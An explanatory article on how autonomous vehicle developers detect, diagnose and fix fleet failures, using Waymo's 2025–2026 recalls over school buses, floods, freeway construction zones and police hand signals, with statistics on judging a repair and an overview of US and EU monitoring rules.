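1. Notice the event, through an automatic trigger in the car or a report from a passenger, a bus driver or the police.
2. Find the cause in the stored object list, predictions and planned paths.
3. Search the fleet's data for similar cases, including those in which the car waited correctly.
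4. Label them, for instance with the moments when the stop arm went out and came back in.
5. Retrain the network, or change a hand-written rule.
6. Test the new version on cases held back from training and on ordinary drives.
7. Release it to a few cars, then to the rest.
8. Measure whether the event happens again.

A mistake in the second step can waste all the later ones. For example, more labelled pictures of stop arms should help if the software missed the arm, but they won't if it detected the arm and the planner didn't stop the car.

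The search has to include cases in which the car behaved correctly. Without them, a retrained network may learn to wait behind every parked bus, and nobody can calculate the failure rate. Ten wrongly passed buses are a 10% failure rate if the fleet encountered 100 stopped buses, but only 0.01% if it encountered 100,000.

### Why an automatic trigger misses things

A trigger is a rule such as "save the last 30 seconds if the car brakes harder than 4 m/s²". That rule finds many near-collisions, but it doesn't save a recording of a car that rolls smoothly past a school bus. A developer can add a rule for driving past an extended stop arm, but if the software misses the arm, the same error that makes the car drive on also prevents the recording from being saved.

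The California Public Utilities Commission defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which a car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 of them during the peak of a power cut, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The measure is useful for finding cars that block traffic, but it has a similar gap because it doesn't count cars that should have stopped and didn't.

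Developers can look for what their triggers miss by checking random samples of ordinary driving, or by running slower, more accurate software on stored recordings. Reports from outside the company also help. NHTSA's first school-bus inquiry, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), began with a media report. A crash is much harder to overlook. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company's mandatory crash report led to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). According to the NTSB, the car had been travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit the child, who reported minor injuries.

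A company can also use two independent sources to estimate how many events both missed. Suppose its triggers find 20 wrongly passed buses, cameras on the buses record 15, and 10 events appear on both lists. The triggers found 10 of the 15 events the cameras recorded, or two-thirds. If they also found two-thirds of all events, there were 30 in total, and 5 are on neither list. The estimate is too low if both sources tend to miss the same events, for example because the buses in one district have no cameras and Waymo's cars rarely drive there.

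### Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and the owners even if it has already repaired every car, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains. Waymo owns its cars and updates their software remotely, sometimes months before it files a recall, so a software recall rarely means that cars go to a workshop.

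| Recall | Vehicles | Known incidents | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 reported collisions, 2022 to 2024 | Software, complete by 26 December 2024 |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | Software, 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | 1, on 20 April 2026 | Restrictions on where and when cars drive, from 20 April |
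| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13, in April and May 2026 | Software, 16 to 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11, from 1 October to 9 November 2026 | No freeway driving while Waymo develops new software |
| Officers' hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision, on 8 May 2026 | Software, mid-September to 6 November 2026 |

The first row comes from CBS News' *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles prone to hitting road barriers*, the next three from Waymo's filings with NHTSA, and the last two from press accounts of two further filings.

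All these cars have lidar and radar as well as cameras, so the recalls aren't evidence about vision-only systems. They show how a system with many sensors handles situations that are rare for one car but happen every week in a large fleet. The gates and chains are the only clear case of a detection failure. NBC Washington reports that the software sometimes failed to detect thin objects, which is plausible because a chain covers few pixels and returns few laser pulses.

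### Stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. According to NHTSA's opening document, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and along the bus's left side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened its inquiry on 17 October. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency considered it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

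In a statement in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the angle at which the car approached. This could explain why the car set off, since stop arms are on the driver's side of a bus. But most of the incidents in the recall had a different cause.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted on 10 December, the affected cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus and then drove on too early. The software contained a rule for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The rule had long been harmless until a release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the waiting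 car as blocking the bus and moved the car.

The cars had evidently recognised that they should stop, so the fault in these incidents was in prediction and decision. They also show why developers can't assume that an update affects only the part they changed. A test of the prediction software alone might have shown an improvement, because the failure occurred only when the new predictions were combined with the old rule.

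Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that cars were passing stopped buses more often. The company decided on 30 October to release a repair outside its normal schedule and finished releasing it on 17 November. But this cause can't explain any incidents from before the August release, and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases since May.

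In Austin, the school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses by early December. In one, a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The Robot Report adds that five of the 19 happened after Waymo had assured the district that it had updated the software. The district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours when children travel to and from school until the repair worked, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. Waymo would have lost about eight hours of service each school day, but the pause would have removed most of the risk even if nobody knew the cause.

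### The remote agent who answered "No"

The incidents continued in 2026. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one in Austin on 12 January, in clear weather and daylight. An empty Waymo car travelling in the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. It then prompted a remote assistance agent in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the stopped bus.

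The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The report doesn't cover what the agent could see, how long the agent had to answer, or how confidently the software had recognised the signals. If the software's confidence was low, the fault began with recognition, and the agent failed to correct it. If its confidence was high and it still followed the agent's answer, the developers gave that answer too much weight. Changing the rule about blocking priority vehicles doesn't fix either fault.

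Testers therefore need to test the remote agents too. They can send agents recorded scenes, with the same video quality and time pressure as in service, and count the wrong answers. Suppose the fleet sends agents 1,000 such questions a month about buses with active signals, and agents wrongly answer "No" once in 200. Those errors alone would send five cars a month past stopped buses. The software could reduce the risk by sending the question to a second agent whenever the first answer contradicts its own detection, since waiting a little longer for a parked bus does little harm.

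The NTSB has added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began, so it may not appear until 2027 or early 2028. He also thinks the December recall did not fully solve the problem.

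On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall repaired the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

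### How many uneventful encounters show that a repair works

Both statements can be true, and neither settles whether the repair worked. The faulty release was in most cars for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and almost a year has passed since then, so more incidents after the repair could still mean a lower rate. The later incidents do show that the repair didn't remove the problem.

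Early figures from Austin suggest that the November repair made little difference at first. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reports an average of 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November and a twentieth citation by 1 December. By early January the district had counted about two dozen, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). That is roughly four more in about four school weeks, compared with the six expected at the old rate. If the repair had no effect, there would still be a more than one-in-four chance of seeing four or fewer violations in that time.

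The months since March are better evidence. There were about 32 weeks between the beginning of April and 9 November, or 20 school weeks if the summer holidays took up 12. At the old Austin rate, there would be only a 5% chance of two school weeks without a violation, so 20 in a row are strong evidence that something improved. By the rule of three, the rate is now probably below 3/20, or 0.15 a week, a tenth of the old rate.

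This calculation assumes that citations are a steady share of all violations. A violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer records the car and somebody acts on the recording. The comparison is fair if Austin's cameras caught the same share of violations before and after the repair. But the number of citations could fall without any improvement in the software if the district changed how it reports violations, or if Waymo's cars now avoid streets with buses at school times.

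Counting encounters instead of weeks avoids part of this problem. Suppose the cars wrongly passed one stopped bus in 500 before the repair. The number of encounters without a wrong pass that would support each claim, at 95% confidence, is:

| Claim about the repaired software | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| Better than before (below 1 in 500) | 1,500 |
| At least ten times better (below 1 in 5,000) | 15,000 |
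| At least a hundred times better (below 1 in 50,000) | 150,000 |

The developer learns very little from 500 uneventful encounters, because the unrepaired software would have a 37% chance of the same result. One wrong pass raises the 15,000 in the second row to about 24,000. The encounters also have to resemble those in which the software failed. Thousands of encounters with buses from behind on a wide road show little about how the software handles a bus approached from a side street.

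Nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can do this calculation with real numbers yet. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, how Waymo had learned of each incident, and when remote staff may let a car proceed. Waymo claimed in December 2025 that the repaired software was better than human drivers around school buses. Checking that claim also requires knowing how often human drivers pass stopped buses on the same streets. Cameras on the buses could provide the rates for both Waymo cars and human drivers if they recorded the vehicles that stop as well as those that pass.

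### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that this happened in San Antonio.

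According to the filing, the software detected the hazard and identified it as a possible flood, so the error seems to have been in its decision. But the right decision depends on the water's depth, which is hard to measure because a puddle and a metre of water can look the same from above the surface. Waymo doesn't state in the filing what depth the software estimated or how uncertain that estimate was. If the estimate was badly wrong, perception was partly at fault.

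Waymo reacted the same day by keeping its cars off faster roads at times and places where flooding was likely. This limits where and when the cars drive but doesn't improve the software. It also depends on weather forecasts and maps, which can miss a sudden downpour or a blocked drain. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The road restrictions are an interim remedy, according to the filing, and NHTSA requires Waymo to file an amended report describing the final one.

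### Construction zones and closed lanes

Waymo's cars had trouble with closed roads long before the recalls. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reports that in April 2024 one of them pulled over in an area blocked by cones beside a San Francisco freeway ramp, and five others got stuck there too. At that time the company used Bay Area freeways only with a human driver. It began offering driverless freeway rides in late 2025.

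Six incidents followed in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars did not recognise signs showing that ramps were closed, and drove into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a passenger in one May incident said that the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, with police chasing it.

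For Phoenix, the filing clearly describes a recognition failure but does not specify whether the software missed the signs or misread them. For the Bay Area, Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Those causes need different repairs, because a car that swerves through cones to avoid a slow lorry may have identified every cone correctly.

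The June software was meant to address both. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, four days before the last car had the new software. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a repost of a news story, dates the return to 29 July.

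Cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn, after the June repair. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without a collision. It mentions none between the repair and October. The lack of reported incidents over the summer may have been luck, or the roadworks, routes or software may have changed in the autumn. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo says that in unusual circumstances a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. This description doesn't explain why the cars did so.

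The clusters are typical of a fleet in which every car runs the same software, but this also means that one car's failure can warn the developer about the others. If the first car to enter a closed lane had alerted the company at once, staff could have directed the others away from it within minutes, without knowing the cause.

### California's freeway ban

Two incidents in early November led California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, to intervene. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. Rivers reports that the car briefly used the shoulder before police blocked it.

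On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on California freeways, for passengers or for testing. The DMV found an "imminent hazard" to public safety, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. It said the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May. According to Freedom Bunker, rules the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 allow it to restrict part of a company's operations, when it might otherwise have had to do nothing or suspend the whole permit.

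Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other cities too. It still serves ordinary streets and tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The ban has no end date. At the end of November it was still in force, and the new software was not ready. Potter reports that Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before the ban is lifted. The published condition does not specify how many closures the cars must pass without an error.

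### The officer behind the traffic

The other November recall concerns the car's memory of things that are briefly hidden from view. According to AutoSpies, the filing describes a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer for a moment, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A crash report that Waymo submitted to NHTSA (2026) probably describes the same event. It lists the location as Austin, the speed as 8 mph and the damage as property damage only.

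The car stopped, so it had seen the officer and understood the signal. The software then stopped obeying the instruction while the officer was out of view. If it kept every instruction in force indefinitely, the car would remain at the intersection after the officer had left. Testers can check for both errors on a closed track by hiding an actor playing the officer behind a van for one, three or ten seconds, and varying whether the actor is still there afterwards, has left, or has begun to wave the car through.

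This repair took much longer than the one for school buses. Waymo began installing it in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. Until they were repaired, the cars kept driving through intersections where a similar crash could happen. AutoSpies attributes the late recall filing partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should respond to officers.

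### Low injury rates and repeated failures

Waymo's cars nevertheless appear to injure people much less often than human drivers do. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025, and adjusts the human rates for injuries not reported to the police and for the parts of each city where Waymo drives. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

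Most of the researchers work for Waymo, though they used public crash data that others can check. NPR reports that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* also support the company's claim. Potter quotes more recent figures from Waymo of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. The Los Angeles Times did its own analysis of federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

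The peer-reviewed study's data ends before Waymo offered driverless freeway rides, so it can't show how safe those rides are. The data also predates the software releases involved in the school-bus and freeway incidents, and 56.7 million miles are far too few to compare deaths.

Passing stopped school buses would barely affect a comparison of injury rates, even a perfect one. The 12 citations in Waymo's filing fell within about seven weeks, in which the fleet drove some 14 million miles, or one citation per 1.2 million miles. If one such pass in 100 injured a child, this would add less than one injury per 100 million miles, compared with the roughly 77 reported injuries that human drivers cause over the same distance. The fleet's overall injury rate would still look excellent, although children getting off those buses would face a risk that a careful driver would not impose.

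The injury rate across all driving is the right figure for deciding whether replacing human drivers with these cars reduces injuries. But most driving involves no school buses, floods or roadworks. To decide whether the cars may drive on freeways or near schools at 8 a.m., regulators need the failure rate in those situations.

### What the rules require after launch

US rules rely mostly on reports after something has gone wrong. NHTSA does not approve automated driving systems before they go on the road. Its Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes, and recall law requires them to report safety defects they discover. If a car passes a school bus without hitting anybody, there is no crash to report, so the agency has to learn of it from the company, the public or the press. It can then demand data, as it did from Waymo, and from Tesla in EA26002. A company that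 fails to answer can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The European Union requires more monitoring in advance. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. In countries that have adopted it, manufacturers must have processes to monitor incidents the system causes, close safety gaps that appear after the cars are on the road, and report critical incidents to the approval authority.

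These duties cover most of the repair cycle, but a manufacturer can have a documented process and still watch for the wrong events. An auditing authority can test the process by taking a known incident that an outside report revealed, such as a car passing a stopped bus, and checking whether the company's own monitoring would have found it without that report.
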